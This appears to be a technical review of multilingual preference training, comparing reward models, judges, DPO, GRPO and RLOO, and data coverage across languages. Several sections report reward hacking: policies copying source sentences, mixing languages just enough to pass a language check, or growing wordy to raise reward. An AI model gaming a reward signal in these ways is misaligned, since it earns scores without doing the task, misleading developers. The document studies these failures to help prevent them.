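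Explicit scores don't always generalise better than implicit ones in mathematics and code. After training on chat, the explicit models were right 51.3% of the time on one mathematics test, hardly better than guessing, while the implicit models were right 73.7% of the time. On code, the explicit models scored 75.4% and the implicit models 83.0%. On another mathematics test, both scored about 59%. Razin and colleagues don't explain the reversal. It could matter for transfer to new languages, because people who write in a different language often ask about different subjects too.

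Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found a more consistent advantage for explicit scores. They trained reward models from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on one English dataset at a time. They then tested them on other datasets, mostly chat and summaries, but didn't test generalisation to mathematics or code separately. Explicit and implicit reward models were equally accurate on new examples from the training dataset. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

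### Judging well without being able to write

Implicit reward models might be less accurate because they have to learn to write good answers as well as judge them. Razin and colleagues tested this idea with the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but computer scientists know of no quick general method for finding one.

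They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid route and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, and the explicit one picked it 98.0% of the time. But when they asked the same implicit model to write a route for each network, it produced no valid routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

They also proved that this is possible in general. An implicit reward model can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one while meeting this limit:

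P(correct answer after training) ≤ P(correct answer before training) × e^(δ/β)

If δ is twice β, the limit is e², or about 7.4. A model that started with a one-in-a-million chance of writing a correct answer would still have at most about a seven-in-a-million chance, even though it ranked every pair correctly.

This refutes the idea that an implicit reward model must learn to write before it can judge. It also counts against part of Swamy and colleagues' account. They found that scorers built from token probabilities were less accurate than explicit ones, and attributed this to the difficulty of learning to write.

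The experiment doesn't refute their main argument, which is about how good the policies are. Razin and colleagues accept that easier checking may explain why policies trained with a reward model usually beat DPO policies. The experiment also clearly shows the gap between judging and writing, since one network judged routes almost perfectly but couldn't write any.

Training with an explicit score wouldn't necessarily have produced a better policy. The policy in the proof multiplies the probability of each correct answer by e^(δ/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Reinforcement learning would ideally reach exactly this policy if a perfect reward model scored correct answers δ higher than wrong ones and β set the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is strong and the starting model is weak, the policy still can't do the task, even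 with a perfect reward model.

### Ranking accuracy is not writing quality

An implicit reward model scores an answer by how much training has changed its probability, but the text the same model writes depends on how high the probability is now. The model's accuracy at ranking answers therefore doesn't measure the quality of its writing. Suppose training raises the probability of a good French answer from 0.1% to 0.3% and lowers that of a bad one from 60% to 55%. The implicit score ranks the good answer higher, but the policy still writes the bad one more than half the time. A policy can also write much better than before and still misrank two answers it would almost never write.

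The low accuracy of implicit scores in French is therefore not evidence that DPO policies write poor French. The low accuracy matters more when developers use those scores to train a policy. Lin and colleagues trained a 2B Gemma model with DPO, then trained it for two more rounds on its own answers, scored by either an explicit or an implicit reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on English prompts rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit scores and to 11.1% with implicit ones.

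Razin and colleagues suggest that DPO policies may depend on exact wording in the same way implicit scores do. This could explain why Dang and colleagues found larger gains from RLOO than from DPO in languages other than English, but so could Swamy and colleagues' argument that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy.

Yang and colleagues' figure for English pairs also allows a rough comparison of judging and writing within one model. In the four other languages, their Llama model kept about three-quarters of its English improvement in win rate, but only 29% of its English margin as a judge when the prompts were in those languages. The improvement in writing therefore seems to have transferred better for this model, although the judging figure is very imprecise, with 100 pairs per language, and the two measures differ in kind.

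## When does a reward model mislead a policy in a new language?

A reward model misleads a policy when the policy can raise its score without writing better answers. This can happen even if the reward model ranks ordinary answers accurately, because an accuracy test contains only certain kinds of answer and the policy may produce others. The risk seems highest in languages that the policy writes poorly and for preferences that differ between cultures. But the policy doesn't always pick up the reward model's weaknesses. In Norwegian, for example, a policy trained with judges that wrote clumsily still became fluent.

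### How an accurate scorer can give bad training signals

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to a correct Norwegian answer and −2 to a wrong one, whether the wording is natural or clumsy and translated. If every pair in the accuracy test has one correct and one wrong answer, the reward model scores 100%.

Now suppose a second reward model is the same, except that it adds 0.3 points for clumsy wording. It also scores 100%, because 0.3 points can't outweigh a difference of 4. The table shows how GRPO would adjust a policy that writes eight answers to a prompt:

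| The eight answers | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 4 wrong, all natural | correct +1, wrong −1 | correct +1, wrong −1 |
| All correct, 4 natural, 4 clumsy | no change | clumsy +1, natural −1 |

In the bottom row, the second reward model's scores are 2.3 and 2.0. Their average is 2.15 and their standard deviation is 0.15, so GRPO turns the 0.3 difference into a full +1 and −1. Once the policy answers correctly, it has only clumsiness left to learn. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its push towards clumsy answers would be about 13 times weaker than its push towards correct ones in the top row.

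The first reward model doesn't cause this harm because it doesn't reward the policy for changing its style. The second can make clumsy answers more likely only if the policy sometimes writes them.

### Fluent Norwegian from clumsy judges

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, 2026) tested whether a policy picks up its judge's poor Norwegian. They started from NorMistral 11B, a version of the language model Mistral Nemo with extra pretraining on Norwegian. After brief SFT on 1,000 English conversations, they trained it with on-policy reinforcement learning on translated prompts. The judge, the chat version of Mistral Nemo, graded the answers for qualities such as correctness and safety, but not fluency. They also gave the judge a good English answer to each prompt.

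For comparison, they trained NorMistral by SFT on machine-translated answers to the same prompts. The third model was Mistral Nemo itself, which had gone through its developer's multilingual but mainly English post-training. Five native speakers compared the fluency of the models' answers to 100 prompts, with ties counting as half a win:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first model |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning vs translated SFT | 67.5% |
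| Reinforcement learning vs Mistral Nemo | 91.8% |
| Translated SFT vs Mistral Nemo | 87.5% |

About a third of the comparisons between the two NorMistral models were ties, so 67.5% means roughly 51% wins and 16% losses. The large leads over Mistral Nemo are weaker evidence about training methods, because Mistral Nemo lacked the extra Norwegian pretraining, but they do show that a policy can write much better than the model judging it.

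To try other judges, Samuel and colleagues trained an automatic fluency scorer, which agreed with the native speakers 85.5% of the time when the speakers had a preference. It scored eight judges between 39.0% and 84.2% for fluency, but the policies trained with them all scored between 92.1% and 94.2%. The policy trained with the least fluent judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, scored 93.1%.

On-policy sampling explains this well. The judge only changes how likely the policy is to repeat its own answers, which were already fluent, whereas SFT trains the policy to imitate translated sentences. Even a little translated text made the policy less fluent. When Samuel and colleagues replaced the 1,000 English conversations with translations, fluency after reinforcement learning fell from 94.2% to 91.0%.

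The training also penalised the policy for moving away from its starting model, which should protect fluency too, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of on-policy sampling. Such a penalty doesn't guarantee fluency, since Dang and colleagues' RLOO run collapsed despite having one. All eight judges also understood Norwegian well, scoring 86 to 92% on a reading test, so the results don't show what would happen with a judge that could barely read the language.

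### When the policy has little fluency to protect

Reinforcement learning damaged fluency in an experiment on Thai. In *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained SmolLM3-3B, which has weak Thai, to write Thai titles for Chinese news. They began with SFT on 10,000 translated titles, then used reinforcement learning on 100,000 Chinese examples, with a reward for how well the Thai output matched the Chinese source.

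Longer titles could mention more of the source and earn more reward. The reward was zero for output that wasn't mostly Thai and included penalties for length and repetition, but the policy still became wordy, less fluent and worse at following the format. The length penalty applied only to answers more than 2.5 times as long as the median in their batch, so it couldn't stop all the answers from getting longer together.

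Another pass through the 10,000 translated titles repaired most of the damage. A language model preferred the final policy's titles to those of the model before reinforcement learning 72.3% of the time. So translated examples helped in Thai but hurt in Norwegian, probably because NorMistral already wrote fluent Norwegian and SmolLM3 was weak in Thai to begin with.

### A preference for translated text

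Some judges, like the second reward model in the example above, are biased towards translationese. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o pairs of texts in 30 languages. One text in each pair was written by a person, and the other had been machine-translated into another language and back. GPT-4o showed little bias in high-resource languages but often preferred the machine-translated text in low-resource ones.

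The judge tended to prefer texts whose internal representations were closer to English and whose wording was easier to predict from an English translation. These are correlations, but they suggest that resemblance to English can lead a judge to prefer a text that is no better than the alternative.

A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to its bias towards machine-translated text. Zhang and colleagues measured this bias as the share of consistent verdicts that favour the machine-translated text. One version of the judge they trained had 86.6% accuracy and a bias score of 0.150, while another had 85.9% accuracy and a score of 0.053. Their full method, which separates the features associated with translationese from those used for judging, reduced the score to 0.083, compared with 0.247 after ordinary SFT. These tests cover only judges, so they don't show whether a policy trained with the improved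 judge would write more naturally.

Not every reward model has this bias. The one that Dang and colleagues used nearly always ranked translated answers as worse, though the untranslated answers also came from a stronger model. Developers therefore need to test the reward model they plan to use, preferably with native speakers. In the Norwegian study, each person took 15 to 20 hours to rate 300 pairs. Samuel and colleagues used those ratings to check the policies, not to correct the judge, so it remains untested whether auditing the judge before training helps.

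### Rewarding the wrong language

A reward model may also favour an answer because of the language it is in. The evidence doesn't agree on which language benefits:

- Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked seven language models to choose between an English answer and one in another language. Most favoured English answers when the question was in English, despite an instruction to ignore the language. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus almost always favoured the other language.
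- Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, compared English answers with their own Chinese translations. Four judges called 82 to 98% of the pairs ties, and chose Chinese more often than English in the rest.
- Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, scored the same answers in 23 languages. Explicit reward models gave English the lowest average score, and lower-resource languages tended to score higher.

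The third result matters most for RLHF because it concerns explicit reward models. In one example, a poor answer to a question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. If every answer to a prompt is in the same language, a constant shift cancels out when GRPO or RLOO subtracts the average reward. But if the policy can choose its language, it could gain about eight points by switching to Ukrainian without improving the answer. The study measured only scores, so this effect on a policy is a prediction.

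Subtracting a separate offset from each language's scores helps only partly. When every answer above a fixed score was accepted, the share accepted differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. The offsets reduced such gaps by 60.9% on average, but some of the gap remained because the spread of scores also differs between languages. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a similar correction, based on the similarity its scorer assigns to translated answers in each pair of languages.

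Comparing answers only within one language is simpler. *CROCO* did this with some success, but it didn't test ranking answers across languages.

### Can a language check prevent this?

Translation shows why a check is sometimes necessary. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, examined MetricX, a leading automatic scorer of translations. It gives scores from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. For one English sentence that was supposed to be translated into Chinese, four faulty outputs scored:

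| Output | Score |
|---|---|
| Chinese translation, written out twice | −2.91 |
| Korean translation | −2.36 |
| Reworded English sentence | −3.08 |
| Chinese translation with invented extra content | −2.05 |

The scorer deducted only about 2 to 3 of 25 points from each output, even the one still in English. An accuracy test made up of Chinese translations would not detect this failure to penalize the wrong language. Reinforcement learning can amplify such errors, and some policies learned to copy the source sentence instead of translating it.

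Liu and colleagues changed the reward so that any output in the wrong language scored −25. They also added a reward for matching each word in the source to a word in the translation, which discourages omissions and additions. With the new reward, their model clearly outperformed LLaMAX, a strong open translation model, across 1,414 language pairs.

A policy can also exploit a crude language check. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a policy that had to reason in the target language while also earning reward from a stronger judge. It often mixed English, Chinese and the target language, using just enough of the target language to pass. Liu and colleagues found that an ordinary language detector struggled with such mixtures, so they added a tool that finds and removes passages in other languages before the check.

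Stricter checks can reduce accuracy. When Huang and colleagues rewarded their German-trained policy for reasoning in the language of the question, its accuracy dropped to 52.0%. Such a reward makes more sense when users need to read the reasoning than when they need only the final answer.

Developers can also look for exploits before training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested a draft of their reward on deliberately bad answers and found three flaws, one of which let fluent reasoning with no calculation earn reward. Testing beforehand takes less work than discovering a flaw after the policy has learned to use it, but it catches only the exploits developers think of.

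### Preferences that should not transfer

A reward model can mislead a policy when it successfully transfers cultural preferences to a new language. Suppose English-speaking raters like direct refusals, and a reward model learns to prefer them in every language. A Japanese policy might then become fluent and accurate but too blunt for its users. Language checks wouldn't detect this, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model would only slow the change.

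Zhang and colleagues built CARB, a cultural-awareness benchmark with 8,576 sets of four answers covering ten cultures. The questions concern cultural knowledge, values, safety and language, including idioms. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an explicit reward model, was right on 90.1% of *M-RewardBench* pairs in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, but picked the best of four CARB answers only 72.6% of the time. Choosing from four is harder, but a gap remains after allowing for that, since the first score is 80% of the way from chance to perfect and the second is 63%.

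English results can also mislead someone choosing a judge. INF-ORM, an explicit reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B, beat the general-purpose model Qwen3-235B by 6.0 points on the English part of CARB but trailed it by 14.1 points on the Vietnamese part. Questions about values were the hardest.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the answers to see what affected the scores. A good judge's score should change a lot when an answer gets a cultural fact wrong, and little when the answer is reworded, translated or stripped of the culture's name. Only three of the ten judges they tested met this standard. The other seven judges' scores changed more with the superficial edits, and a policy could learn to exploit this sensitivity.

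Training on preference data about culture improves a reward model's score on CARB. A 7B Qwen model trained to write out cultural criteria before judging improved from 62.6% to 78.8%. Another 7B judge, trained on comparable data with a different method, improved from 54.6% to 75.5%, so most of the improvement probably came from the data. Both gains might be smaller on questions from another source, because the researchers prepared some of the training data themselves.

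### Languages the judge barely understands

The Norwegian result depends on a judge that is competent in the language, and not all judges are. In the multiple-choice test by Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B did little better than chance in Swahili and Yoruba, even when both answers were in the same language. The gap between English and other languages was larger in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering.

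A reward model can mislead a policy in a new language when it can't interpret the content and instead consistently rewards something else, such as length or resemblance to English. Random errors are less dangerous because they weaken the training signal without changing its direction. If its errors are random, a reward model that picks the better of two responses 55% of the time provides a tenth of the training signal that a perfect one would.

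Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured whether each of five LLM judges gave the same verdict on an answer and its translations, using a total of 25 languages. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across five tasks, kappa averaged only 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Larger models and multilingual training didn't reliably improve agreement.

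These figures make the judges look less consistent than they were. Every answer in the test was correct, so a good judge should accept almost all of them, and kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance when one verdict is so common. On one reading task, GPT-3.5 was right 97.7% of the time but had a kappa of 0.14, which implies that it gave the same verdict in two languages about 96% of the time. On mathematics, where GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, the same calculation gives about 80% agreement, which is a more serious problem. For Llama 3.3 70B, English and Telugu verdicts on mathematics agreed almost exactly as often as they would by chance.

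Language models' judgments also agree less with people's in some languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a study in which kappa between people and language models was 0.49 when they compared two answers and 0.31 when they graded one at a time. Agreement was much lower in Bengali and Odia. The higher agreement when comparing two answers is another reason to train on comparisons, but the weakest languages still need to be checked separately.

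Combining judges cannot reliably replace such checks. Fu and Liu found that a majority vote of three models was usually more consistent than the worst of the three, but on yes-or-no verdicts it beat the best one on only two of five tasks. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a vote across language versions of the same question raised accuracy by about one point on four datasets and lowered it by 9.6 and 16.5 points on the other two. If the judge is weak in most of the languages, its wrong votes can outnumber its correct ones.

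## Which languages does the training data for a policy need to cover?

A policy needs pretraining text in every language it will write, and a reward model needs it in every language it will score. Preference labels can usually come from English. Prompts in a few languages often work well for widely used languages, but low-resource languages benefit most from prompts of their own.

### Five kinds of coverage

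| Kind of coverage | What a new language needs | What other languages can supply | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Enough for the policy to write passably | General knowledge and reasoning | High, but nobody knows the minimum amount |
| SFT examples | Few or none if the policy already writes well | Following instructions, answering in the user's language | Fairly high for high-resource languages, low for others |
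| Prompts for policy training | Little or nothing if high-resource, a real share if low-resource | Most of the gain in high-resource languages | Moderate |
| Preference labels | Local labels for culture and manners | Judgments of correctness, safety and helpfulness | Fairly high, except for culture |
| Languages the reward model understands | The language itself | The rule for scoring answers | High |

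### Pretraining text

Extra pretraining can substantially improve a model's performance in Hebrew. For *Dicta-LM 3.0*, Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of three existing models on about 100 billion tokens of Hebrew and 30 billion of English. The 24B model's average on six Hebrew tests rose from 66.0 to 72.5, and its score on Israeli trivia rose from 58.5 to 82.7. Its average on three English tests fell by only 1.3 points. Preference training is unlikely to teach a model as many facts, because it mostly makes the model favour some of its possible answers over others.

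Adding languages can make a model worse at the ones it already covers, especially if the model has less capacity. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared pretraining on 12 languages with pretraining on 200, keeping the amount of text per language the same. Models trained on 200 were generally worse at predicting text in the original 12. This decline was 66 to 84% smaller in models with 32 expert sub-networks, only some of which process each token, than in models with one.

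The number of languages a model officially supports is a poor indicator of how well it writes them. Salamanca and colleagues (2026) pretrained the small model Tiny Aya on 70 languages, but *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that it underperforms in low- and mid-resource languages.

### SFT examples

Early studies found that SFT in a few languages could make a mainly English model useful in many others. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) concluded that two or three were enough, and in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024) the gains levelled off within six languages. In *No Optimal Language Set Exists for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024), the older model BLOOM-7B did best with 13 or 14 languages and got steadily worse as the number rose to 52.

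That last experiment used a fixed computing budget, so each new language left less training for the others. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) instead gave every language the same number of examples. They ran SFT 220 times on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using one to ten languages, to train them on school mathematics and calling software tools. Adding one language to English-only training data improved results on languages absent from both training sets in 74% of comparisons, and on English in 75%.

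They also pooled the runs in a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Including the test language in training added about 9 points of accuracy. Going from one training language to ten added about 3.6 points on top of that.

In Spanish and Japanese, the larger models did at least as well after training on six or nine other languages as after direct training (on English plus the test language). In Bengali and Swahili, training on nine other languages matched direct training in 62.5% of cases and did worse in the rest. But the nine-language runs used four and a half times as many examples as direct training, so variety alone may not replace direct training even in Spanish.

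Few low-resource languages have many examples written by people. *BYOL* (2026) reports that the Aya Dataset contains 204,000 such examples in 65 languages, but only 688 in Chichewa. The paper fills this gap with translations from five high-resource languages.

### Prompts for policy training

The best controlled evidence on prompts comes from mathematics with an automatic check. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it in 11 languages. They compared adding languages with simply adding more English problems:

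| Training prompts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 in English | 54.2% |
| 2,000 in English | 55.8% |
| 1,000 in English, plus the same 1,000 in Russian | 57.9% |
| 3,000 in English | 57.1% |
| The same 1,000 in English, Russian and French | 58.4% |

Adding Russian to the English data raised accuracy by 3.6 points, but doubling the English data raised it by 1.6, so nearly half of the improvement could have come from more data. Further languages helped less. According to the curve Yang and colleagues fitted to their results, going from two languages to eight adds roughly 1.6 points. Russian, Bengali, German and Chinese all worked as the second language, with modest differences.

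The test prompts specified which language to use. Without that instruction, the English-only policy answered in the wrong language 75.8% of the time, while the policy trained on English and Russian did so 0.4% of the time. Their accuracy without the instruction was almost equal, at 57.8% and 58.4%. Training on Russian prompts therefore seems to have led the policy to solve problems in the user's language, with little effect on its mathematical accuracy when the prompt didn't specify a language.

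The closest evidence for chat is the experiment by Dang and colleagues, in which training on five languages worked as well as training on 23 for open-ended prompts but worse for summaries. Tasks that draw on documents in several languages may also need wide coverage. *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that performance on such a task fell as the researchers removed training languages.

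Prompts take much less work to produce than labels. A prompt is usually short and can be translated without anyone judging an answer, whereas a label requires two complete answers and someone who can compare them. Raters in the Norwegian study by Samuel and colleagues needed three to four minutes per pair, so labelling 50,000 pairs would take 2,500 to 3,300 hours per language. Labels also go out of date as the policy's answers change, while the policy can generate new answers to the same prompt throughout training.

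On-policy training doesn't require written answers either, provided the policy sometimes writes good ones. Suppose 30% of its Swahili answers are readable. A group of eight sampled answers will include at least one readable answer 94% of the time, and the reward model can favour it. If only 1% are readable, 92% of groups will contain none, and training will mostly compare bad answers with each other, so the policy first needs more pretraining or SFT in Swahili.

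### When preference data makes a language worse

Preference pairs in the target language can do harm if the model barely knows the language. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, translated 3,000 English preference pairs into each of five languages and used them to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared DPO with their own method, cross-lingual ranking preference optimisation (CRPO). CRPO gives the model a prompt in the target language and four answers, ranked from best to worst:

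1. the good answer in the target language
2. the good answer in English
3. the bad answer in the target language
4. the bad answer in English

The ranking therefore puts quality first and uses language to decide between answers of equal quality. The four answers form six pairs, and CRPO trains the model to give the higher-ranked answer in each pair a higher implicit score. Each pair's weight depends on the difference between the answers' assigned values and on where the model currently ranks them. CRPO also trains the model to imitate the good target-language answer.

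The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the SFT model, averaged over the three models:

| Method | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.9% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 37.6% | 31.4% |
| CRPO | 63.2% | 66.2% | 64.8% | 52.2% | 46.7% |

DPO made all three models worse in both Swahili and Bengali. CRPO did better, but still did worse than the SFT model in three of those six cases. The Skywork reward model's scores showed less damage from DPO in Swahili. Mistral's answers still scored much lower after DPO, but Llama 3's scored slightly higher.

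The experiment shows that a few thousand preference pairs can't be relied on to make up for weak knowledge of a language. It used translated answers, though, and training on the models' own answers might have given a different result.

### Labels from translators' corrections

Preference labels can also come from work translators have already done. Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, treated a translator's corrected version of a machine translation as the chosen answer and the uncorrected version as the rejected one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on only 100 pairs of translations from English into each of eight languages.

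Confidence-aware preference optimisation (CAPO) raised the model's average score on a chat test from 7.03 to 7.40 out of 10, while DPO raised it to 7.09. CAPO raised scores by 0.36 points in French, Spanish and Japanese, which were not in the training data, and by 0.39 in the four tested languages that were. These results are encouraging but uncertain, because the test had only 80 prompts per language.

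The explanation for CAPO's advantage is doubtful. CAPO drops DPO's reference model and adds this term to the difference between the two answers' scores:

α × log π(chosen) / log π(rejected)

Pokharel and colleagues intend the ratio to be larger when the model clearly prefers the chosen answer, but because log-probabilities are negative, the published formula makes it smaller. If the log-probabilities are −20 for the chosen answer and −40 for the rejected one, the model ranks the pair correctly and the ratio is 0.5. Swapping the two values makes the ranking wrong and raises the ratio to 2. Something else must therefore explain the gain.

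### Letting the policy choose its practice languages

Developers can also spread a fixed number of sampled answers across languages. Ordinary GRPO samples every answer in the question's language. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* proposes language-routed policy optimisation (LRPO), which reserves some answers for the question's language and chooses languages for the rest.

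LRPO treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which slot machine to play while still learning how well each one pays. It keeps a score for each combination of topic and language, and another for each combination of region and language. For a question about French customs, it adds the "regional knowledge" scores to the "France" scores and turns the totals into probabilities:

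probability of a language ∝ e^(total score / τ)

τ starts at 1 and gradually falls to 0.3. If two languages have total scores of 0.6 and 0.3, LRPO picks the first 57% of the time at the start and 73% at the end, so it explores early and settles later. It also picks some languages at random. After every few training steps, it moves each score towards the average reward that answers in that language have recently earned.

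The reward measures how similar an answer is to a reference answer, with a correction for each pair of languages, and is zero if the answer is in the wrong language. The researchers trained three small models on 4,885 examples in 14 languages. The table gives average scores over five tests:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | LRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.4 | 22.2 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.6 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
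| Gemma 3 4B | 45.8 | 46.7 | 46.9 |

Only Qwen gained clearly more from LRPO than from GRPO, and mostly in mathematics. In languages left out of training, Qwen scored 19.1 with LRPO and 19.4 with GRPO.

Learning which languages to use may not be necessary. A fixed mixture with 75% of the answers in English and 25% in the language of the question reached 31.9 with Qwen, close to LRPO's 32.2. LRPO's result also depended on a short round of SFT on answers to 420 prompts, which taught the model to answer in a specified language. Without this step, LRPO scored 30.4, the same as GRPO.

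### Language mixtures in released models

Dicta-LM 3.0 shows how one team divided its data between English and a single target language:

| Stage | Language mixture | Source of the Hebrew data |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 75% Hebrew, 25% English | Mostly web pages, social media, news and books |
| SFT | About half and half | Mostly translations by the team's own base model |
| DPO | About half and half | Mostly translations, with some of the model's own answers |
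| GRPO | Both languages | Translated mathematics and tasks specific to Hebrew |

The DPO stage used about 260,000 examples. For 15% of them, the 24B model wrote a new answer, and GPT-4o judged whether it was better than the original chosen answer. Shmidman and colleagues don't compare other mixtures, so their results show that a half-and-half mixture can work, but not that it is the best.

They also found that when a web search returned a long result in a different language from the prompt, the model continued in the language of the result. Counting the languages in the training data would not have revealed this gap, which they fixed by adding preference pairs for that situation.

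Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) covered far more languages in *Building Multilingual Bridges*. They trained a version of Tiny Aya to reason in the user's language, using SFT alone. The data included about 2.2 million English reasoning examples, 4.9 million ordinary instruction examples in 67 languages, and translated reasoning in 44 languages. They limited most languages to 5,000 translated examples because reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens, which makes translation expensive and prone to errors.

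On each of six tests, the model reasoned in the language of the prompt more than 93% of the time on average, including in languages without translated reasoning. Its accuracy was close to that of a counterpart trained to reason in English, except on hard mathematics, where it scored 11.1% and the counterpart scored 18.6%.

A smaller experiment compared training on translated reasoning in one, two and ten languages. With more languages, the model more often reasoned in the user's language when the training data had no translated reasoning in that language, and accuracy stayed about the same. But each added language also brought up to 5,000 more examples, so the effect could partly come from the extra data.

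A policy's training prompts also need to cover the right tasks. M-Thinker-7B, trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics in five languages, scored 32.6% on the same hard mathematics test. On open-ended writing in languages other than English, it scored only 30.0 out of 100, while Tiny Aya scored 85.8.

### A plan for 20 languages

Suppose a team serves users in English, 16 other languages with plenty of text, and three low-resource languages. It can train on at most 50,000 prompts, and all its preference labels are in English.

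The team should first test the reward model. The team can do this by translating 500 labelled English pairs into each of the other 19 languages, with native speakers correcting the translations into the three low-resource ones. If the reward model scores 80% in a language, the margin of error is about 3.5 points. Native speakers should also read about 100 of the policy's answers in each low-resource language to check whether it writes passably.

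If both models pass, the team could divide the prompts like this:

| Languages | Prompts per language | Total |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 16 well-resourced languages | 1,500 | 24,000 |
| Three low-resource languages | 6,000 | 18,000 |

The policy would then train on its own answers with RLOO or GRPO, comparing answers only within a language and getting no reward for answers in the wrong language. With eight answers per prompt, the reward model would score 400,000 answers, far more than people could label.

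Some of these choices have much better support than others:

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| English labels for the reward model | Good evidence for well-resourced languages, judgment for the other three |
| The policy's own answers | Good evidence where it already writes well |
| All 16 well-resourced languages instead of a few | Mixed evidence: wider coverage helped summaries but not open-ended answers |
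| Extra prompts for low-resource languages | Evidence from puzzles, mathematics and tool use, little from chat |
| The exact numbers of prompts | Judgment |
| The size of the initial tests | Judgment |

The low-resource share is large partly because a small amount of Swahili did little in the puzzle experiment by Dobler and colleagues.

If the policy's answers in one of the three languages are mostly unreadable, the team should leave that language out of reinforcement learning, add pretraining text, and then do SFT with translated answers before testing it again. If the policy writes well but the reward model's accuracy is close to chance, the team needs a different judge, perhaps one that can also see a good English answer. The order of these steps is a judgment, but the losses in Swahili and Bengali are a good reason not to start reinforcement learning in a language while it has either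 problem.

After training, native speakers should compare the new answers with the old ones. At the pace of the Norwegian raters, 300 comparisons in each low-resource language would take 45 to 60 hours in total. The margin of error would be about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a loss as large as DPO's in Bengali but too large to detect a small gain.
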